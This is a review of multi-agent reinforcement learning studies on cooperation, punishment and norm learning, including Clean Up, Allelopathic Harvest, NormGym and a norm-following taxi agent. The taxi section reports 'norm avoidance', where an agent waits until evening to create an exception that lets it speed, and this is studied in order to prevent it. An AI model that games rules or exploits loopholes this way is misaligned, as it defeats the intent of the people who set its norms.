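One study of inequity aversion added an estimate of what the other agent can expect to earn from its present position. In the game Clean Up, an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing lately, so its past rewards make it look far behind, even though new apples are about to grow. When agents had a strong aversion to being ahead and saw the true rewards, they stopped eating apples, and nobody earned anything. Adding the estimate roughly doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents in this game.

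Agents can also avoid the problem by comparing contributions. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), an agent in Clean Up loses reward mainly when its reputation is lower than its peers', and to a lesser extent when they contribute much less than it does. Because this reward depends on what agents have done, it is not a preference over payoffs alone.

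The table gives Mohamed and colleagues' results for five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, averaged over eight runs:

| Preference | Information about others' rewards | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
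| Benevolence | Estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| SVO | True rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| SVO | Estimates | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Clean Up, agents that had to estimate rewards cooperated nearly as well as those that could see them. Inequity-averse agents did better when they estimated rewards, but this does not show that hiding rewards improves cooperation, because the inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards used the 2018 design, which has no look-ahead.

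The benevolent and SVO agents with estimates used them to adjust how strongly they learned from each action, rather than adding them to their reward. When other benevolent agents added the same kind of estimates to their reward, they earned 1,512 in Clean Up and left the poorest agent with nothing, much like agents with true rewards. The more even division is therefore due to the method of learning, not the lack of information.

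In Harvest, true rewards gave the highest returns, except under inequity aversion, where agents fired at one another so much in some runs that the average return was far below zero. Hughes and colleagues had seen one envious agent save the apples, but with heavy losses from fines, and this result suggests that such losses can be much larger. The researchers also tested agents that rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else. These agents earned 302, compared with 271 for inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards, and their poorest member earned 31. This comparison is a reason not to credit the improvement over selfish agents to a concern for fairness.

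### Who does the costly work

In Mohamed and colleagues' third game, Escape Room, agents escape through a door. With five agents, the door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent at the door gains 10. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two escape. Selfish agents never learn to open the door.

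Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with either true rewards or estimates, and benevolent agents with estimates averaged 15.7. In all these groups, however, the same agents paid in every episode. Inequity aversion did not prevent this because the running total reset each episode and the agents had no record of who had paid in earlier episodes.

The researchers then gave agents a record of what each one had earned over many episodes, and reduced the value of an agent's gains if it had been ahead. The inequity-averse agents began to share the cost. The poorest agent's average rose from a loss of 1 point per episode to a gain of 1.3, while the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

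The total fell because the agents had no convention for deciding whose turn it was, and a preference for equal payoffs does not provide one. Exactly three agents pulled the lever at the first step in only 18% of episodes, the rate expected if each agent decided independently. Better information about past earnings didn't help.

Roles also became fixed in Clean Up. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning among benevolent agents with true rewards and 51% among inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, compared with 40% under an equal split. In Harvest, one benevolent agent with true rewards took about 560 of the group's 657 points. A group can therefore earn a high collective return even when most of its members would have good reason to leave.

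### Tuned weights and visible rewards

These experiments show that preferences over payoffs can produce cooperation among learning agents, and some show how. It is less certain how well a designer could reproduce the results elsewhere, because the researchers chose the weights after trying many in the same game. For Clean Up with five agents alone, Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings. They ran the chosen settings again with new random seeds, which reduces the risk that the results came from lucky runs but doesn't test whether the settings would work in another game.

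The best weights vary widely between games. In Escape Room, the inequity-averse agents did best with an α of 0 and a β of 1, which penalized them for being ahead but not for being behind. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and the envious agent that policed Harvest needed an α of 5. Nobody has found a single setting that works across these games, and a designer usually couldn't run a real group hundreds of times to tune the weights.

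Results also depend on what agents can see. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the 15-by-15 window used in the 2018 experiments, their inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up, because the look-ahead was inaccurate for positions that the agent had never experienced itself. Benevolent agents with estimates still earned about 1,280.

The choice of measure affects which design looks best. In Clean Up, the setting with the highest collective return used true rewards whether the group had three, five or seven agents. On a measure that drops sharply if any agent earns very little, a setting that used estimates instead scored highest at all three group sizes.

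The need to see other agents' rewards is a more basic limitation, and estimating those rewards removes only part of it. During training, each of Mohamed and colleagues' agents still receives everything the others see and do. The estimates are also accurate only if all agents value the same events equally. In another test, two of five agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1. The estimating agents could not detect this, but agents that saw the true rewards did not respond to it either. Under every method, the two agents ended up with about twice the return of the others. The researchers' example of agents that would not report their rewards to one another is self-driving cars from different manufacturers. To train such cars with this method, the manufacturers would still have to share what each car saw and did.

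## Simulations of agents rewarded for enforcing what their group enforces

Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that get an intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does, so any cooperation they learn comes from avoiding punishment. These agents have to observe only when one agent punishes another, whereas agents with preferences over payoffs have to see or estimate what the others receive.

### A field that grows best in one color

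In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the two games in the study, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Agents can replant berries in a different color, but this takes time they could have spent eating.

Berries of a color grow faster the more of the field that color covers. A field of one color therefore produces three times as many berries as an even mix of all three. Suppose an agent gets one berry per minute from an even mix, and so three per minute from a single color. If it eats whatever grows, its points per minute are:

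| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |

Every agent gains if the group agrees on a color, but they disagree about which one, like the diners who prefer different restaurants. This is the start-up problem, because an agent that plants red wastes its time if the others plant green. Once a color is ahead, the group also has a free-rider problem, because each agent would rather eat while the others finish planting.

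*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game with 24 agents, five colors and no reward for enforcing anything. When all the agents preferred the same color, they planted it until it covered about 58% of the field, and then each left the remaining planting to the others. When four equal groups preferred different colors, they kept replanting one another's berries and earned little.

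Groups of unequal size did better. In one population, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 were split among three colors. Each group at first planted its own favorite, but two of the smaller groups later switched to red, although red berries gave them half the reward of their favorites. Conventions can therefore form among agents that care only about their own reward. When the groups were equal in size, making one color brighter on the screen determined which color won, much as Grand Central Station stood out to the people in Schelling's experiment.

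These agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 200 steps. Conventions became more complete when the researchers disabled the beam. The ability to punish does not help by itself, since agents can also use it to drive rivals away from berries.

### The Classifier Norm Model

In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, agents punish with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

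Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network separate from the one that chooses its actions. The training data is the public record of when agents fired at others in range (disapproval) or held fire (approval). The classifier takes a single image of what a potential punisher sees and estimates the probability *p* that the group would punish. Agents hold fire much more often than they shoot, so the training gives both kinds of event the same total weight. The classifier therefore predicts disapproval (*p* of at least 0.5) for any scene that accounts for a larger share of the shots than of the decisions to hold fire, even if most agents hold fire in that scene.

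The prediction determines the agent's intrinsic reward:

| | Classifier predicts disapproval | Classifier predicts approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent punishes** | +α | −β |
| **Agent does not punish** | 0 | 0 |

In Allelopathic Harvest, where an ordinary berry is worth 1, an agent gains 0.2 (α) when it punishes in line with its group and loses 0.4 (β) when it punishes where the group would not. An agent that never punishes receives neither the bonus nor the penalty. These parameters are different from the α and β of inequity aversion.

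Agents learn to comply by trial and error. If the others tend to fire at agents that eat without planting, those agents get frozen and fined more often, so they earn more by planting.

Because the classifier receives one image and not the events that led to it, an agent's appearance has to show what it has done. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats may turn gray, which is usually the color of a free-rider. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate around its mouth, whom a parent can scold without having seen the theft. In early versions of the game, when nearly the whole field was one color and there was little left to plant, agents rapidly recolored berries so that the others would not mistake them for free-riders. The researchers then changed the rule so that agents turn gray less often as the field becomes more uniform.

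### Results in two games

The other game is a version of Clean Up with a start-up problem. It has two types of pollution, and apples grow well only if one type clearly outnumbers the other. Agents get no apples if they clean both types equally, so the group has to choose which type to clean as well as find enough cleaners. Here α is 1, the value of an apple, and β is 2.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with ordinary learners that lacked the enforcement reward. Over 20 training runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the most common color came to cover more than half the field on average, and the groups earned a higher collective return than ordinary groups did. The coverage is not directly comparable with the 58% in the 2020 study, which used a different number of colors and a different growth rule. In ten runs of Clean Up, the agents favored one type of pollution over the other, and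 their collective return was again higher. The returns include points lost to punishment but exclude the enforcement bonuses. The paper shows them only in graphs, and they vary widely between runs.

The agents did better without fighting less. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and went up in Clean Up, but who got hit changed. In Allelopathic Harvest, gray agents (the free-riders) and agents that planted the second most common color were more likely to get hit than agents that planted the most common one. This gives free-riders a reason to plant and planters a reason to choose the most common color.

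This explains how agents in the model overcome both problems at once, but the color a group settles on depends partly on chance. If agents plant blue early in training and punish free-riders, their classifiers learn to approve of blue planters, and the enforcement reward strengthens the pattern. Some groups settled on blue for this reason, although no agent prefers blue berries. By the table above, these agents would still earn more than twice what they would from an even mix. But if they all switched to red, half of them would double their reward and the rest would lose nothing.

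This loss does not affect the enforcement reward, which depends only on whether an agent punishes as the group does. An agent with a social value orientation of 45° would rank red and green above blue because both give a higher total, but it would have no preference between them. An inequity-averse agent that prefers green would rank blue above red, because it earns 3 points a minute in both cases but half the group earns more than it does when the field is red.

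Most of the planting patterns lasted once established. Nearly all the change came in the first 100 million steps of training. After that, one group fell back into free-riding, a few others shifted slightly, and some of the mostly blue fields drifted.

### Removing parts of the design

The researchers then changed one feature at a time, using only Clean Up and ten runs for each change.

In one test, each agent trained its classifier only on punishments it had seen itself, which gave it fewer examples to learn from. The group earned less than it did with a public record of all punishments, but still more than ordinary agents. A public record therefore helps but isn't essential, which is important in settings where nobody would maintain one.

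Another test used 0.9 for both α and β. An agent could then profit from an unjustified punishment that gained it an extra apple, which is worth 1. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary agents, so the model seems to work without a penalty twice as large as the bonus.

The third change, letting the classifier keep learning, had the largest effect. Collective return rose sharply at first and then collapsed. In the standard design, the classifier stops learning after 50 to 100 million steps, depending on the game, while the agent's behavior continues to change.

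Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause but suggest two explanations, both of which begin with the norm making free-riding rare. Agents still occasionally fire at random, including at cooperators. These accidents could then make up much of the record, and the classifier would learn to recommend punishing cooperators. Alternatively, the classifier could lose what it had learned about how the group treats free-riders because it no longer has examples to train on, and free-riding could then return. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but it also prevents the agent from learning any norm that its group adopts later.

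### Rules that benefit nobody directly

A model that reinforces whatever rules a group happens to enforce could produce rules with no practical use as easily as useful ones. Human societies have many such useless rules, and some evidence suggests that they help a group maintain its more useful ones.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine trips recorded by ethnographers, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. None of this seems to improve the hunting, but the others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to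 anyone else, but they stress that such a rule can mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

In the model, each interaction involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. The potential rule-breaker complies only if the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point from compliance and loses 1 from a violation. If the rule is silly, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Punishers signal in every interaction that they will punish, which slightly lowers their own payoff. Anyone can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if enough of the others are punishers.

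Members do not know how many punishers there are, but they learn a little about the number from each bystander they see. Silly rules let them learn without risking a loss. If nine of every ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for each important interaction instead of one.

The simulations used groups of 100, with punishers making up 60% in the first two tests:

- Some groups were already confident of the true proportion, as if each member had seen 50 bystanders. Silly rules then only added costs. An important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average to a member, who is the victim half the time. With nine silly interactions for each important one and a signaling cost of 0.02, a punisher would spend 0.2 points on signals for that gain, and groups like this collapsed quickly.
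- Other groups started with the same estimate but much less confidence, as if each member had seen two bystanders. With a low signaling cost and nine silly interactions in ten, about 75% of the groups survived 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that did lost most of their members.
- When the proportion of punishers really fell to 40%, membership was no longer worthwhile. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which saved their members from further losses.

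Silly rules therefore helped members judge correctly whether to stay in the group, as long as signaling reduced their reward only slightly. But the model fixes in advance who punishes, so it does not explain how anyone learns to enforce a rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an artificial agent should distinguish silly rules from important ones, even if people enforce both. Silly rules can differ between groups for no reason, while differences in important rules usually have a cause. An agent that cannot follow every rule should also give up the silly ones first. A norm-compliance reward that penalizes every violation equally would not lead it to do that.

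### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether a silly rule can help agents learn to enforce rules. Eight agents gather berries of 24 colors, each worth 4 points. One color is poisonous. Eating it has no effect for 100 steps, after which every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which color caused the harm. Berries are plentiful and the agents barely compete for them, so this is not a social dilemma.

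The researchers compared three conditions: one with no rules, one in which eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and one in which eating a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent that broke a taboo was marked by a change of color that the other agents could see but it could not. A punished agent always lost 35 points. The agent that punished it lost 20 points if the target was unmarked but gained 15 if the target was marked, nearly as much as it would get from four berries. Each correct punishment therefore reduced the group's total by 20 points.

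Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, agents were punished soon after eating a taboo berry, and they learned in stages. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, because they lost points for doing so. Next they became better at catching marked agents, so correct punishments rose. They learned to avoid the taboo berries last, and punishments then declined because there were fewer violations. By the end, groups with either set of rules earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

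The harmless taboo sped this up by giving agents more violations to practice punishing early in training. The skill of chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same whichever taboo the agent broke. More reliable punishment then made it easier for agents to learn what to avoid. Later in training, groups with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

Köster and colleagues compared collective returns over ten equal periods of training, with 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions. Groups with the extra, silly taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The test statistics imply large differences of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, although the last is not significant after correction for testing ten periods. The advantage disappeared once both kinds of group had learned to enforce the useful taboo.

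Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant, perhaps because all these populations punished a lot. Tests that placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent gave similar correlations (−0.86 and −0.46).

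An earlier account of the experiment, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), includes further tests. The benefit of the silly rule tended to be larger with more agents, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though none of these trends was steady. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, went back to punishing unmarked agents after having stopped.

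### What the designers supplied

The taboo experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule when given a reason to do so. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the taboos and a "hefty reward" for punishing violations, so they have not shown that agents would develop either by themselves. The Classifier Norm Model goes further because its norms arise from the agents' own behavior, but the designer still provides the motive to enforce them. Vinitsky and colleagues gave every agent this motive, so their results do not show how many enforcers a group needs.

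Both designs also give agents a ready-made way to sanction. The beam always hurts its target, and in the Classifier Norm Model all agents treat firing it as disapproval. Real sanctions are more ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers honk to warn one another as well as to complain, although people can usually tell which from the context. Even in their games, agents also fire at rivals to get at berries or apples, and these shots are recorded as disapproval too, so a group could in principle learn to punish an agent for standing next to a ripe berry. The classifier also needs a visible cue such as the agents' colors, so the model could not learn a norm against something that leaves no visible trace, like breaking a promise.

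*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a human sanction mainly as a message to everyone who sees or hears about it, and argues that standard reinforcement learning has trouble with learning from sanctions given to others. The Classifier Norm Model captures part of this learning. Its agents learn whom to punish from other agents' punishments, but they mostly have to be punished themselves to learn how to behave.

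Agents built on language models seem to have a similar limitation. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models as newcomers in simulated communities such as a café or a clothing store. Each community enforced one of 50 arbitrary norms, for example about which door to leave by or how to line up. Any agent that broke the norm was marked with a red X that everyone could see, and the marks were always accurate. After 200 steps of interaction, the researchers tested the newcomers in new situations, and the best model finished its task without a violation 55.3% of the time. Models sometimes corrected their behavior after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from seeing others comply or get sanctioned, and additional training barely improved this.

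## Norms written in by designers and norms inferred from behavior

If language models learn so little from watching a community, the obvious remedy is for a designer to write down the community's norms and train the agent to follow them. Alternatively, the agent can infer the norms from the group's behavior, which takes longer but doesn't require anyone to write them down.

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the ability to work out norms "normative competence". A competent agent notices sanctions, identifies the behavior that caused them and adjusts what it does next. The essay distinguishes this from compliance, which means following norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A selfish agent can be competent without being compliant if it learns which violations others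 punish and avoids only those. An agent with an internal penalty for violations has a motive to comply, but it can still break a norm it has misunderstood.

### A taxi with written norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent on explicit rules. The main example is a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a passenger. One norm forbids stopping on the road, with an exception for taxis. The exception doesn't apply if the taxi is off duty, a parking spot is nearby, or the road is high-speed.

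Different parties can supply these conditions. Here the taxi company supplies the exception for taxis, and the police supply the condition about parking spots. The system treats the norm and each condition as arguments that can attack one another, and an argument stands only if every argument attacking it is defeated. A taxi that stops on the road beside a half-empty parking lot breaks the norm, because the nearby spots defeat the exception.

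The system does not subtract a penalty from the taxi's reward for each violation. Alcaraz advises against this because a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. The violation penalties discussed earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma have this weakness. A penalty of *k* = 2 deters an agent from defecting to gain 1 point, but not to gain 3.

Instead, the taxi learns two separate estimates for each action: how much reward and how many violations to expect. It discards every action except those with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. In one of the thesis's examples, the passenger is standing near a parking spot and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

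| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. With a penalty of 30 points per violation, it would have stopped on the road, since 70 points is still more than 60.

A strict ranking has the opposite problem, because even a tiny increase in the risk of a violation outweighs any reward. Alcaraz also tested a version with a tolerance margin, which keeps actions whose expected violations are close to the minimum. In a layout where the shortest route crossed a bit of pavement, the taxi with a margin of one violation drove over it, while the strict one avoided it. The margin makes the taxi more flexible, but the designer again has to decide how much rule-breaking is acceptable.

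The taxi learned to follow three norms on a 10-by-10 grid over two million training steps. In the basic version of the task, it earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. The world is small, but the result shows that an agent can learn to do a task while obeying written norms that have exceptions.

Written norms are also easier to check. After an accident, investigators could rebuild the arguments for that moment and see which norms applied. A user can switch an existing norm on or off if the designer has trained the agent for this. However, the agent cannot follow a norm that was absent from its training, so adding one requires retraining.

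### Exceptions that an agent creates for itself

In another version of the task, the taxi lost nothing by waiting as long as it had no passenger. The norm against speeding exempted taxis that were running late, and a taxi counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could speed, which earned it the highest possible reward without breaking a rule.

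Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and people do it too. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners could go outside to walk their dogs. A self-driving tram that may speed only when it is behind schedule could wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed to make up the time.

This is hard to forbid because the same act can be innocent, as when someone would have adopted a dog anyway. Alcaraz therefore has the agent also estimate how likely each action is to create an exception. If another available action would have made the exception less likely, the agent is responsible for the exception, and using it ranks just below a violation in severity. The most elaborate version still lets an agent benefit from an exception it created while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a home energy system might give power to its neighbors and so become entitled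 to buy more from the national grid.

Alcaraz compared the designs on six small cases. An agent that only maximized reward did the right thing in one of them. Three designs with the additional estimates did so in four, five and six cases. The results are encouraging, but each case has only a handful of states, and the two best designs need someone to mark which states count as goals. The method also checks only what an agent does itself, which is a serious gap in a group of learning agents because two agents could create exceptions for each other.

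Written norms can have gaps as well as loopholes. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that no instructions can cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all. People fill the gaps with outside laws and norms, but these are also incomplete. In one of the essay's examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local official then urges the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's criteria do not cover this request, and a written norm against yielding to political pressure might not settle a similar request about a supplier accused of unfair labor practices.

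### Inferring norms from what others do

If agents learn norms from their group, a designer doesn't have to foresee each one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built such agents for a world that combines Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

The agents start with a list of possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 candidates by varying the conditions and numbers in such rules.

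A learner begins with a low probability for each candidate and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever another agent acts:

odds after = odds before × P(action | norm) / P(action | no norm)

P(action | norm) is how likely the other agent would be to act this way if the norm were in force, and P(action | no norm) is how likely it would be otherwise. The learner estimates both by working out what the other agent would plan to do, assuming that agents usually choose whatever serves them best under the rules.

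Suppose the learner thinks there is a 5% chance that taking apples from another's territory is forbidden. It expects an agent that passes such an apple to leave it 90% of the time if the norm exists and 20% of the time if not. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 4.5. The probability is 19% after one apple, 52% after two, and 96% after four. If an agent then takes such an apple, the probability falls to 73%.

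To keep this manageable, the learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to guess what each agent believes. It also evaluates each candidate norm as if it were the only one. Once the learner is confident enough in a norm, the expected penalty for breaking it gives the learner a reason to comply.

In the main test, a learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents that followed five norms, and by the end it was confident of most of them. Agents that learn norms by trial and error take millions of steps, but the comparison is not quite fair because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner began with a reasonably accurate model of how its world worked and a list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

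The hardest norm to learn was one requiring farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. After 300 steps the learner's confidence in the norm was only about 40%, because it could not distinguish an obligation that was hard to meet from one that didn't exist.

When the experienced agents followed all five norms, collective return kept rising. Without the norms, the fields soon ran out of apples. Cleaning the river seems to have helped most, while bans on eating apples in sparse areas made little difference, perhaps because the apples they saved went uneaten.

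### Rules that do not exist

The learner also accepted many rules that nobody followed. It accepted a rule once it assigned that rule a probability of at least 95%. With five norms in force, it had accepted 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of all the rules it accepted were real. This works out to about 13 accepted rules, four of them real norms and nine of them mistakes.

A quarter of the way through the observation period, the learner had found only a quarter of the norms, but 47% of the rules it had accepted were real. As it watched longer, it found more norms but accepted false rules even faster.

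Some of the mistakes came from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that moving then was forbidden. An agent with this belief would have a reason to stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

Other mistakes came from evaluating each rule separately. If agents clean whenever the river is more than 30% dirty, they also clean whenever it is more than 40% dirty. Comparing the two rules would show that the first makes the second redundant. This learner accepted both, which is mostly harmless but lowers the score.

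### Norms passed on and norms invented

Norms last only if newcomers learn them before the older members leave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulation that began with six agents, three of which knew the norms. Each agent had a limited lifespan, and when one died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced it. The simulation covered three generations.

The ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer can learn a general prohibition from all five other agents, but a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. The way agents handled uncertainty probably added to the problem. Every ten steps they drew a new set of norms to follow, in proportion to how likely they thought each one was, so an agent could abandon a duty halfway through and leave less evidence for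 the others.

This difference affects the two standard games unequally. Harvest mostly requires prohibitions, while Cleanup requires someone to clean the river. A group that learned norms this way might avoid stripping the apples in Harvest but leave the river dirty in Cleanup.

In a final experiment, three learners started with no norms. Within 300 steps they agreed on a set of rules, although none punished the others. They occasionally tried out a rule they were unsure of, which made the others more confident that it existed. Many of the resulting rules were useless, since each agent incurs an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believes exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect that agents would develop better norms if they chose more strategically which ones to follow.

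### Language models as newcomers

A language model can write out its own guess about a norm, so it does not need a list of candidate rules. In *NormGym*, the test described at the end of the previous section, each model wrote down its guess and updated it at every step. After 200 steps, Li and colleagues froze the written guess and gave the model new tasks in which the shortest route always broke the norm. A model succeeded only if it finished its task without violating the norm.

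The 50 norms cover where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they line up, and how they share seats, doors and space. The table gives the percentage of successful trials in a familiar layout:

| Type of norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How or when to move | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
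| How to line up | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| How to share | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All norms | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The human figures come from half the norms and use the best performance on each, so a typical person would score lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0% of trials, and none of the small open models exceeded 3.3%. Opus 5's success rate dropped only to 51.3% in unfamiliar layouts, which suggests what it learned was not tied to one room.

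The two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol show that telling the model the norm more than doubled its success rate. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay formally defines competence through a similar comparison, as how close an agent comes to one that already knows the norms, averaged over many possible communities. It also points out that this gap cannot close completely if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished.

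In NormGym, the models' written statements improved mainly after their own violations. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept the rule despite observing 173 unpunished violations by others, until it was itself punished for a different reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would have dropped such a rule long before, because each unpunished violation would have lowered the rule's probability.

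The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that, they kept breaking norms but learned little more from the sanctions. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported relying on what others did, sometimes along with their own mistakes. If a newcomer to a real community learned only from its own violations, it would have to annoy people first, and some violations do lasting harm.

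Li and colleagues also trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. The model never succeeded before training. Training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate to 2.0%, and training it to pick the right norm from a list raised it to 3.9%. The best result, 13.7%, came from training it both to act and to judge whether another agent's action was a violation.

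These results may not hold for the strongest current models, because the most capable models tested, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both now have successors. The training experiment used a much smaller model, so it provides little evidence about whether training would help a large one.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

An agent that learns from others can also pick up behavior that has nothing to do with norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room* with a community of language models that debated difficult exam questions. A small model joined two others that enforced one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others refused to share their reasoning and did not explain why.

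The newcomer could not learn the norm just by remembering the last ten debates, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They then added a separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. This helped a great deal, but the results varied widely with the norm, the design of the component and the model that ran it.

The researchers also gave the existing members some habits that they did not enforce. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every response had to contain all four. In general, the setups that followed the norm most often also copied irrelevant habits the most, even when copying was penalized. Components that tracked which messages were refused copied somewhat less.

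Li and colleagues got a better result when they added an irrelevant habit to NormGym. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, they chose eight norms that the model had already mastered, and NormGym publicly marks every violator. A newcomer learns much less from a bare refusal to answer. Models probably separate norms from habits more easily when sanctions are clear, but many real sanctions are more like the refusal.

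Children also copy unnecessary actions, but Wynn and colleagues point out that they do so because they think the actions are norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation or a cost. The models did not copy less under these conditions.

### Combining statements with observation

Alcaraz raises a similar objection to inferring norms from behavior alone. People who take something from a store usually pay for it, and people going to the tenth floor usually take the elevator, but only paying is a norm. Records of behavior may also include people breaking rules, or reflect rules that apply to humans but not to machines.

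Sanctions would help separate these cases, since nobody objects when a person takes the stairs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include sanctions in their experiments, but they note that their method could use sanctions as evidence that a norm exists. Including them might have removed some of the false rules, although there would be no sanctions to observe for a rule that nobody breaks.

A more promising approach is to treat what people say as evidence alongside what they do. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an agent that learns a game's rules this way. The agent raises the probability of a set of rules if they fit its own experience, and also if a person who believed them would be likely to give the advice it received. A language model estimates this likelihood. The rules are about how a game operates, but the same calculation could apply to norms. A written norm would start with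 a high probability instead of 5%, so the agent would need much less observation.

By the same calculation, if a sign said 50 km/h and everyone drove at 60, the agent would gradually infer that the real norm was different. This is useful when a written rule is out of date, but not when the designer wants the agent to follow the rule regardless of what others do. Designers could fix a few norms in advance and let the agent learn the rest, as long as they can decide which ones to fix.

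In part of the Pinocchio system, a person states the norm and an algorithm extracts the exceptions from records of behavior. This makes sense because exceptions are numerous and tedious to write down. But the algorithm could treat common violations as exceptions, so someone would still have to review the result.

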